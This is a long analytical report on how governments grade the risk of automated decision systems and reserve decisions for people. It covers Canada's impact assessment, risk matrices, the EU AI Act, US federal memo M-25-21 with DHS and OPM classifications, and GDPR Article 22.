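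The directive's scope is least clear for triage, the sorting of applications before an officer opens them. IRCC says a tool needs no assessment if it neither makes nor recommends a decision about a client. It lists its study permit triage, which uses rules written by officers, as not needing one. The Secretariat's guide includes triage by complexity if a machine sets the criteria, and warns that rules based on officials' own judgment can bring even a simple system within the directive. The two positions may be compatible, but a department that reads the scope narrowly will not complete the questionnaire.

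### Published scores and what they leave out

In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a tool that helps manage employment insurance work has a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. This put it at Level I, where the directive then required no peer review and no notice to claimants. IRCC (2023) gave one of its tools a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35, which put it at Level II. Neither assessment earned enough mitigation points for the deduction, so the final scores equal the raw scores. The Secretariat has revised the scoring several times (Kaye, 2024, *AI Governance on the Ground*), so the 2023 score of 52 may not be out of 169.

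An applicant cannot tell from a published score why their case went badly. According to IRCC's assessment, the department may keep the tool's rules secret to protect the integrity of the immigration system. That is a fair reason, since people could tailor false applications to known rules, but the secrecy means outsiders have to take many of the assessment's answers on trust.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared IRCC's assessment of its visitor visa triage system with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The official documents described safeguards and limited impacts. Applicants could not see how officers or software had weighed their files, so they compared cases to guess at the criteria. They also experienced waiting as a harm in itself, which the paper concludes the assessment does not adequately capture. The questionnaire asks how long the effects of a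 decision last and whether they are reversible, but someone stuck in a queue may miss a funeral or the start of a course before receiving a decision. People who post on Reddit about visas are probably more frustrated than most applicants, so the study is better evidence that these harms exist than of how common they are.

Having two teams score the same system separately and comparing their answers would test consistency directly. The evidence for Canada is less direct. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) aimed to clarify the questions and align them with their intent and with how departments interpret them. It also proposed that a senior official approve a summary of how each system meets the directive, so that the Secretariat could verify compliance. The Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision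 Making* page lists a guide meant to make answers more consistent. These steps don't measure how far teams disagree, but the Secretariat would have had little reason to take them if teams' answers were already reliable.

Even a small disagreement in scoring can change a system's level. Two careful teams might give the housing agency's system 84 and 88 points, a difference of about 2% of the maximum. The first score puts the system at Level II and the second at Level III.

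### Grids of likelihood and severity

Australia's federal government uses a risk matrix, a grid that combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI* has agencies rate each risk as follows.

| Consequence of the harm | Low risk if the harm is | Medium risk if it is | High risk if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Possible or less likely | Likely or almost certain | (never high) |
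| Minor | Unlikely or rare | Possible or more likely | (never high) |
| Moderate | Rare | Anywhere from unlikely to likely | Almost certain |
| Major | (never low) | Rare or unlikely | Possible or more likely |
| Severe | (never low) | Rare | Unlikely or more likely |

Agencies use the grid to rate each possible harm on a list that includes discrimination, loss of privacy and barriers to public services, whereas a Canadian department gets one level for the whole system. Separate ratings make it harder to hide a serious harm among several minor ones. But the ratings are not tied to any form of human oversight, so two agencies could both find a high risk of discrimination and respond quite differently.

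The words for each level of consequence also need interpretation. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table*, unfair discrimination is minor if it affects a small number of people in fairly isolated cases, and severe if it is pervasive and does grave harm across much of the population. An error that causes one disabled tenant to be evicted is hard to place on that scale, because the harm is grave but the case is isolated. The table also covers damage to the government's reputation and rates a minister's loss of confidence in the agency as severe, so an agency could rate that loss of confidence higher than the tenant's eviction.

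Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), voluntary guidance for private organisations, uses a simpler grid that rates the severity and probability of harm as either high or low. An organisation uses the grid to choose between a human in the loop, a human "over" the loop who supervises and can take control, and no human involvement. It should also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. The framework gives the example of an online shop that recommends products automatically. Because a poor recommendation does little harm, the shop can operate the system without human involvement even if poor recommendations are common.

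*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses a grid that replaces likelihood with the system's influence, meaning how much its output counts compared with other evidence. The other axis is the consequence of a wrong decision, which includes the severity of the harm, its probability, and the chance of detecting the error in time. The paper applies the grid to three sectors.

| Use | Influence | Consequence | Risk | Oversight |
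|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving bank loans | High | High | High | A loan officer holds final authority and can suspend the system |
| Predicting which students will struggle | High | Medium | Medium-high | A teacher or counsellor reviews each result before acting on it |
| Scheduling patients' appointments | Medium | Low | Low to medium | Staff monitor the system and step in if something goes wrong |

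Measuring influence is useful for systems that only assist officials, because a score that an officer weighs against five documents is less dangerous than the same score used alone. But an agency cannot fix a system's influence in advance. If busy officers start to accept every recommendation, a system rated as low influence has high influence in practice, and the agency would have to track how often officers depart from the recommendations to notice the change.

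The step from risk to oversight is also imprecise. Kandikatla and Radeljić assign a human in the loop to medium and medium-high risks, and a human on the loop to low and medium ones, so a medium risk could get either. They also suggest that a self-driving car's collision avoidance needs human confirmation or strict human authority. But a car that waited for someone to approve emergency braking would hit the obstacle. Severe consequences justify stronger safeguards, but human approval is only one of the options.

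### Why a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, set out the main mathematical objection in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A matrix sorts likelihood and severity into bands and then combines the bands, which can rank risks differently from multiplying the actual figures.

A simple risk matrix might have two bands for probability and two for loss. A probability above 50% a year is high, and a loss above £50,000 is large. A risk is rated high if it exceeds both thresholds, medium if it exceeds one, and low if it exceeds neither. An agency has three systems to rate.

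| System | Yearly probability of the harm | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | £15,000 | £9,000 | Medium |
| B | 40% | £35,000 | £14,000 | Low |
| C | 15% | £60,000 | £9,000 | Medium |

If the agency requires human review only for medium risks, it will review A and C and let B run by itself, although B has the largest expected loss. Cox shows that this can happen across a whole set of risks when the likely harms tend to be small and the severe ones rare. He concludes that a matrix can then be "worse than useless", because choosing at random would produce better decisions. Public administration often has this pattern of many short delays and a few ruinous mistakes.

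Cox also estimates that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, partly because very different risks share a rating. In Australia's grid, a harm that is almost certain but insignificant gets the same "medium" rating as one that is rare but severe.

A well-designed matrix avoids the worst mistakes. Cox shows that a matrix must meet two conditions for every risk in its top category to be larger than every risk in its bottom one. No top-rated cell can share an edge with a bottom-rated cell, and no top-rated cell can be in the lowest row or column. Australia's matrix meets both conditions, so with suitable bands an agency can avoid confusing a high risk with a low one. The matrix in the three-system example also meets them, but it still rates the system with the largest expected loss below the other two.

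Defenders of matrices can answer that an agency only needs to separate the systems that plainly require close oversight from those that plainly do not, and that it often lacks the figures for a more precise ranking. Cox does not reject matrices either, but advises users to be cautious and to explain the judgments built into them. This defence works well for a first screening, but is weaker where a single boundary determines whether anyone checks a decision, as the line between Levels II and III does in Canada.

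Officials can use numbers instead of bands even when data are scarce. An official who can call a harm "unlikely" and "moderate" can usually also estimate that it has a 10% to 20% chance of happening and would cost £30,000 to £40,000. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives an expected loss of £3,000 to £8,000, a range that shows the uncertainty a rating of "medium" would hide. Words may be the more honest choice for harms with no natural price, such as humiliation or loss of privacy.

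### Agencies that score themselves

In Canada, the senior official responsible for a program is also responsible for the impact assessment of the system the program uses. That official may already have promised savings that depend on full automation. *Bureaucratic Silences (2026)*, a study of Canada's public register of government AI, notes that how well impact assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how officials carry them out.

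The online version of the questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, invites teams to use it as many times as they need while they design a system. This helps teams find out which safeguards would lower the risk, but a less honest team can also use it to find out which answers would bring the score below 51%.

Outside experts are the main check on this, but the score also determines whether a department has to consult them. A team that wrongly scores its system at Level I avoids peer review, where an expert might have noticed the mistake. The 2024 proposal would have reviewers examine the impact assessment as well as the system, which would help at Level II and above. To cover Level I, the Secretariat could rescore a random sample of assessments each year, without telling departments in advance which ones.

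Self-scoring has advantages. The program's staff know its clients and data better than a central office would, and central scoring of every project could take months. Publishing the assessments also lets journalists, lawyers and researchers find bad answers. The Open Government Portal carries machine-readable assessments, such as the one for study permit extensions, and the questionnaire's code is open source, so a critic can change an answer and recalculate the level.

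The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the directive did not properly address whether a department had good reasons to automate, so the 2023 update added questions about those reasons. The fourth review proposed asking how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone.

Kandikatla and Radeljić argue more generally that human review of every system would be slow and burdensome, so agencies need a way to decide where to use it. A score can guide that decision if the agency later checks it against results. If a Level II benefits system produced hundreds of successful appeals in its first year, the department would have good evidence that the questionnaire had rated it a level too low.

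## Listing high-risk uses in law and policy

A Canadian department works out its system's level by answering 65 questions. Lawmakers in the European Union and budget officials in the United States have instead listed risky uses, and the same duties apply to every system put to a listed use. A list is quicker to apply than a questionnaire and harder to game, since nobody can move a system for screening asylum seekers off the list by changing one answer. But both lists exempt systems that have too little influence on the decision, and the main dispute is over how broad that exemption is.

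### What the EU bans

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk in the EU's law on AI: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The law bans nine practices as unacceptable:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- certain predictions that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases
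- emotion recognition in workplaces and education
- the use of biometrics to deduce certain protected characteristics
- live remote biometric identification by police in public places
- the generation of child sexual abuse material, or of intimate images without consent

The first eight bans took effect in February 2025 and the last on 2 December 2026.

Several bans have exceptions, so they don't set a tolerance of zero. Police may use live facial recognition to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Most systems that fit an exception are classified as high-risk instead, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

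The newest ban includes a criterion for acceptable risk. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which added the ban, makes a general image generator illegal if it foreseeably and reproducibly produces the forbidden images and its developer lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, but lawmakers gave no figure for "sufficiently".

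### The eight areas of Annex III

The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The second is when the system has a use listed in Annex III, which covers most of the decisions that public bodies make about people.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
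| Biometrics | Remote identification, emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity |
| Education and training | Admissions, marking, detecting cheating |
| Employment | Recruitment, managing staff |
| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits, credit scores, emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Assessing evidence, predicting reoffending |
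| Migration and borders | Assessing travellers' risk, examining visa and asylum applications |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, influencing elections |

The list is exhaustive within each area, so an unlisted use falls outside the high-risk rules however much harm it does. Annex III has no entry for tax, for example, and a recital of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) states that systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings do not count as law enforcement systems. Software that picks tax returns for audit can therefore fall outside the rules, even if a wrong choice causes a small business months of trouble. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses, subject to conditions in the Act.

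Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose for which its provider, usually the developer, intends it. This test is hard to apply to general-purpose assistants, which can both draft letters and assess benefit claims. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats such an assistant as high-risk if the provider markets it for a wide range of work and does not consistently exclude the listed uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough to exclude those uses if the provider's own examples promote them. An agency that puts a system not classified as high-risk to a listed use can become responsible for the provider's duties.

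Under the guidelines, the European Commission assesses components that work together on a listed use as one system. This includes AI agents that coordinate through linked actions. A developer cannot split a benefits system into separate modules for reading documents, calculating income and drafting refusals, and then claim that each one is harmless.

### The exemption for systems with little influence

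A provider can exempt a system with a listed use if the system meets at least one of four conditions. The conditions are meant to cover systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission illustrates each condition in its draft.

| Condition | Would probably qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting visa documents into fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
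| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Producing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks for quality control | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparatory task | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome or evaluating the case |

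No system that profiles people can be exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their reliability, behaviour or economic situation. The hypothetical housing agency's system would almost certainly be profiling claimants if it used their records to predict which of them were dishonest.

Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's classification, because it does not change the system's purpose. The Commission states that a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so letting a provider use it to avoid the other duties would be circular.

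The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. A system that meets one of the conditions is exempt without a separate assessment of whether it poses a significant risk.

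### Acceptable risk and Article 14

Article 9 of the Act is the closest thing in EU law to a general acceptance criterion for high-risk AI. The provider must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and add controls for those that remain. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must then be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also define metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance and test the system against them.

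The Act does not specify how much residual risk is acceptable. One supplier of benefits software might accept one wrongful suspension per 250 honest claimants, and another might accept one per 50. Both would have followed the procedure, though an authority could challenge the second supplier's judgement.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people responsible must be able to:

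- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The organisation that uses the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the Act allows a human in the loop for one system and a human on the loop for another. Data protection law separately limits decisions made without any human involvement.

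These requirements cover what reviewers must be able to do, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. How many errors they catch matters only under Article 9, if the provider relies on them to reduce the residual risk.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database. One example is software that searches camera footage for a suspect's face. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose the software produces 1,000 false matches and each reviewer catches 80% of them. One reviewer would miss 200, and two would miss 40 if their mistakes were unrelated. But a false match between two people who look very alike is likely to fool both reviewers, so adding the second would help less than this.

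EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation. The rule also does not apply to a border gate that compares a traveller's face only with their own passport photograph, because this is not remote identification.

### The 2026 delay

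The EU postponed most of this before it took effect. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the rules for Annex III uses move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas confirms both changes in its summary of the final text, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The European Union explained that compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that would supervise and assess systems. The late standards are a problem because the law relies on general phrases such as "judged to be acceptable", and the standards are supposed to tell developers how to meet them. The bans already in force remained in force.

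Many public systems have even longer to comply. A high-risk system that was on the market before the Act's cut-off date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also shows. A benefits system that an agency introduced in early 2026 could therefore run for more than four years before these duties apply.

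### High-impact AI in the United States

The American list covers only the federal government's own use of AI. It appears in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum numbered M-25-21 that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent to agencies in April 2025. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration but kept many of its safeguards.

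A use of AI is "high-impact" if an agency relies on the output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with legal force or a substantial effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, risk assessments of foreign nationals, eligibility for benefits, the detection of benefit fraud, and federal hiring and pay. An agency can find that a particular use in one of these categories is not high-impact, but an official must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must normally publish a summary of the finding with its justification.

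The memorandum does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, though Canada's directive can. It also excludes national security systems. Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI, but the intelligence agencies are exempt.

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test under conditions that reflect the expected real-world results, and plan how to reduce risks |
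| Impact assessment | Compare benefits with the existing process, examine the data and effects on rights, and obtain an independent internal review |
| Monitoring | Look for harmful effects and for changes in the system or its context |
| Training | Train and assess the people who operate the system |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight, intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable |
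| Appeals | Offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

OMB requires agencies to "ensure human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases." Each agency has to decide what is "suitable". OMB gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, when waiting for a person's approval would be impractical. The agency still has to decide who is accountable for the mechanism and how to oversee it. This flexibility is sensible, but it also means an agency could meet the requirement with a reviewer who has 30 seconds per case.

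Under the memorandum, agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the practices for each high-impact use, and had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply. Limited pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and cannot delegate the decision.

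### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had prepared and reported mixed results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields in its public inventory for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short.

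Other claims of compliance did not match the published entries. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that staff were still developing the monitoring and nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department listed no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency still had a deployed high-impact use that did not meet all the requirements. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security neither replied nor posted updates.

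Around the time of the deadline, the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system as no longer high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same with two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These changes may well have been correct, since a general office assistant is not usually a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. Still, reclassifying a system takes much less work than testing it, and the pressure to reclassify is greatest just before a deadline.

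FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Energy Department had one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos that it did not class as high-impact. Agencies must justify and renew waivers every year, so an agency that wants to avoid the practices has little reason to request one if it can decide instead that the use is not high-impact. The number of waivers is therefore a poor measure of how often agencies go without the practices.

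### Homeland Security and the "principal basis"

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used that route more visibly than any other agency. Its January 2026 inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not" to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Those 46 made up more than a fifth of DHS's active uses, and many belonged to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

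For most of these uses, DHS said that the technology supports decisions but is not a principal basis for them. One is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS's reason is that ELITE's "outputs are limited to normalized address data". Another is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) reports DHS's reason that the tower "merely alerts" agents when it spots something it has learned to recognise.

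The memorandum gives DHS support for this argument. According to a footnote, AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact category without counting as high-impact itself, because its output may not be a principal basis for the decision. If every tool that contributed to an arrest counted, agencies might have to do impact assessments for search boxes. DHS also has not applied the argument to every tool. It lists Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to check people's identities from their faces and fingerprints, as high-impact.

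But OMB states in the memorandum that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight" of the decision. The phrase "a principal basis" also allows for more than one, so an official's own judgement and a system's output can both be principal bases for the same decision. Showing that a person made the final call therefore does little to show that the use is not high-impact. Under the Biden-era rules, DHS had already classed some tools as not affecting rights because a person reviewed their output, Just Security reported.

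Froude, an analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, argues that DHS's reasoning fails because people cannot review an output without being influenced by it. Taken literally, that would make almost any AI tool high-impact. Her point about the towers is more persuasive. Border agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go, and an alert is surely a principal basis for sending them. It is unclear whether sending armed agents to a person has a significant effect on that person's rights or whether only a later arrest does, and DHS's stated reason does not address this.

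DHS's account of ELITE has the same gap. DHS states that the tool outputs an address, but not how much that address influences officers' decisions. If officers use it to choose which house to visit, an error could send them to the wrong family's home. If they have already chosen the person and check the address against other records, the tool matters much less. DHS's explanation is consistent with both cases, so the public cannot tell from it whether the classification is right.

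DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguards it had previously recorded. DHS also downgraded a database of visa applicants, explaining that it was an advanced search function, and raised a Transportation Security Administration screening tool to high-impact. ICE moved a licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to the pilot stage, where the minimum practices are not compulsory.

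The update also suggests that the rules had some effect, although DHS did not say why it made the changes. DHS filled in most of the missing entries for high-impact uses. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", a 2019 tool that rated, from one to five, how likely people awaiting immigration decisions were to abscond. It also retired software for screening job applicants' CVs.

An inventory helps only with the uses an agency discloses. According to Lawfare, records released through a lawsuit show that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when 23 appeared in the public list.

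### The 2026 memo on federal hiring

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for the federal government, applied similar reasoning to recruitment. Its memo advises agencies that using AI to write job announcements, evaluate applicants and check files before an offer is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM wanted to reassure agencies that treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

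OPM's test for exempting a tool is whether an official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic" and then adopts the work. This is more careful than claiming only that a person makes the decision. OPM says that oversight alone does not exempt a tool. The exemption holds because the official's own review gives the decision a separate justification, so it is reasonable if that review is real.

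Much of the time AI saves in hiring comes from work that officials no longer do. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and it takes 15 minutes to read each file properly, or 100 hours in all. If an official reads every file in addition to the AI's assessment, the review is independent but the AI saves no time. If the official opens only the 40 files that the software ranks highest, the work takes 10 hours, but the software has in effect rejected the other 360 applicants. Some cases fall in between, and checking a good summary can be quicker than writing one. But the more time an agency saves, the less plausible it is that the AI's output had little influence on the decision.

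Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed OPM's clear instructions but called its treatment of applicant evaluations the "most striking example" of the problem. A tool can assess candidates and recommend some without having to meet the minimum practices. He also noted, as OPM's memo does, that agencies can still use a tool labeled high-impact. Applying the label unnecessarily adds some testing and paperwork, but wrongly leaving it off can hurt applicants, who may never learn why they were rejected.

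Once an agency decides that a tool is not high-impact, it also no longer has to do the testing and monitoring that could show whether the exemption was justified. These could check, for example, an agency's claim that its officials review applications independently. A modest fix would be to have officials assess a sample of cases without seeing the tool's output, and compare those decisions with ones made after seeing it, before granting the exemption. If seeing the output substantially changed the decisions, it would be hard to argue that the output was not a principal basis for them.

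### Whether the EU exemption has the same weakness

The EU draft would treat several of these tools differently.

| Tool | US position | Likely position under the EU draft |
|---|---|---|
| Software that evaluates and recommends job applicants | Generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the evidence | High-risk, because recruitment is listed and evaluating applicants is normally profiling |
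| Tower that detects people at the border | Not high-impact, according to DHS | Listed, and hard to exempt because the alerts guide what agents do |
| Software that extracts addresses for deportation officers | Not high-impact, according to DHS | Possibly exempt as a narrow procedural task, unless it belongs to a system that selects or ranks people |
| Flags for benefit fraud that an official checks | Presumed high-impact, but the agency may decide otherwise | High-risk if the system profiles claimants |

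The EU exemption has a narrower test. A provider mostly has to show what task the system performs, which outsiders can check from its design, whereas an American agency asks how much the output counted in a decision, which depends on the official's reasoning. The EU also bars exemptions for systems that profile people, which keeps many of the tools that score applicants, claimants and travellers on the high-risk list, however carefully people review their output.

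One of the four conditions does depend on human review. A system that compares completed decisions with past patterns can be exempt if nobody changes a decision because of its findings without "proper human review". The European Commission interprets this as meaningful and comprehensive review of both the evidence behind the original decision and the system's finding. A provider may not know whether its customers' staff will do that, particularly if they have hundreds of discrepancies to clear in a week. The American approach has the same weakness, but here it is limited to tools that officials use after making a decision.

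Self-assessment is a weakness in both systems. In the EU, the provider classifies its own system and has a commercial reason to offer customers a product with fewer duties attached. It may also know less than a US agency about how officials will use the output. Possible fines give European providers a reason for caution that American agencies lack, but only if authorities look for misclassified systems. The Digital Omnibus kept the duty to register exempt systems but reduced the information providers must enter, so authorities have less evidence for choosing which of these systems to examine.

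The Commission's interpretation is also only a draft, and even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider could argue in court that its scoring tool only does preparatory work for an official's decision, much as DHS argues now. No court is likely to rule on this before the Annex III rules start to apply in December 2027.

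## Reserving some decisions for people whatever the measured risk

An agency that follows the American or European rules for a high-risk use can usually go ahead with it. But some laws reserve a decision for a human, or give people the right to have a human reconsider it, even if the agency can prove that its system makes fewer mistakes than its staff.

### What a perfectly accurate system would lack

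Arguments for human decisions often begin with a machine's mistake. Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody found the error until one person investigated. Her case is a good reason to check a system's output, as the EU does by requiring two people to verify biometric matches, but the reason weakens as systems become more accurate. An argument for reserving decisions for people whatever the measured risk must hold even if the system never gets a fact wrong.

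One such argument is that some laws call for discretion. Suppose the invented housing system correctly finds that a tenant hid a second income, and the law says the agency "may" stop her payments. She hid it because a violent partner controlled the bank account. Whether to stop the money is then a question of fairness, with no agreed right answer from which to calculate an error rate. Legislators often write "may" because they cannot foresee every case. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago who rejects a general right to a human decision, accepts that human discretion can help the law adapt over time.

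The right to be heard is another. Some of the scholars he cites value a hearing even when it will not change the result, because people need to explain their actions and lose self-worth if they can't. An online form lets the tenant describe her circumstances, but it is hard to call that a hearing if nobody reads what she writes.

Dignity is a vaguer reason to reserve decisions for people. Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023) that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Aziz Huq replies that appealing to "dignity" settles little until someone defines it, and cites a survey that found five meanings of the word in US Supreme Court opinions. Perhaps the clearest version of the argument is that the state should not do something grave to a person unless a human has considered whether to do it.

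Finally, someone should be able to answer for the use of state power. A court can question an official, a manager can discipline her, and she can refuse an unlawful order. If a minister orders thousands of unlawful evictions, officials who have to sign each one can slow or stop them, while software will process them overnight. This argument is strongest for detention, deportation and the use of force, and much weaker for paying a benefit, where requiring an official's signature only delays the payment.

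### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 1978, France restricted official decisions based on automated personality profiles, and a 1995 EU directive required every member state to create a right similar to Article 22's. According to Aziz Huq, these earlier laws had little practical effect.

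Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The third matters most to governments, because a parliament can authorise full automation of tax assessments or benefit claims. None of the exceptions depends on how accurate the system is. The GDPR does not cover criminal investigations, which have separate rules.

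The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its main ruling on Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

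The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The judges reasoned that if the score did not count as a decision, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another decide on the loan. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

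A benefits agency that buys fraud scores from a contractor could be in the same position as the bank. If its officials stop payments almost every time a score is bad, the score may count as the decision, even though an official signs the letter. The ruling is less clear about an agency that produces and uses its own scores, because the judges were concerned with a gap that arises among three parties.

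Regulators have begun to impose large penalties for decisions made with no human involvement. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, reports that in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human had intervened. Uber said that it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Regulators would find it harder to judge a company whose reviewers approve every decision within a few seconds.

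Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed loosening it in a Digital Omnibus on data rules, separate from the one that delayed the AI Act. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the proposal was missing from a draft of the member states' first compromise. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed their position in October 2026 and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

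### Germany's discretion rule and France's learning rule

Germany limits full automation by type of decision. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, added in 2017, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion and no "margin of assessment". Discretion is the freedom to choose what to do once the facts are clear. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether a case meets a vague legal standard, such as suitability for a post. A machine could calculate a fee from a fixed table, but it could not decide alone whether to waive the fee for hardship.

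Separate rules let tax and social benefit offices fully automate decisions unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer can create such a reason by writing in a free-text field on the return. This protects the right to be heard with little extra work, because people with unusual circumstances can get an official's attention before the decision, and the office can process everyone else automatically.

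Section 35a fits the argument from discretion well, but it does not separate harmless decisions from harmful ones. Even when a rule leaves officials no choice, a family can lose its income if the software uses wrong facts. The section also limits only full automation, so an authority can use software for a discretionary decision as long as an official formally makes it.

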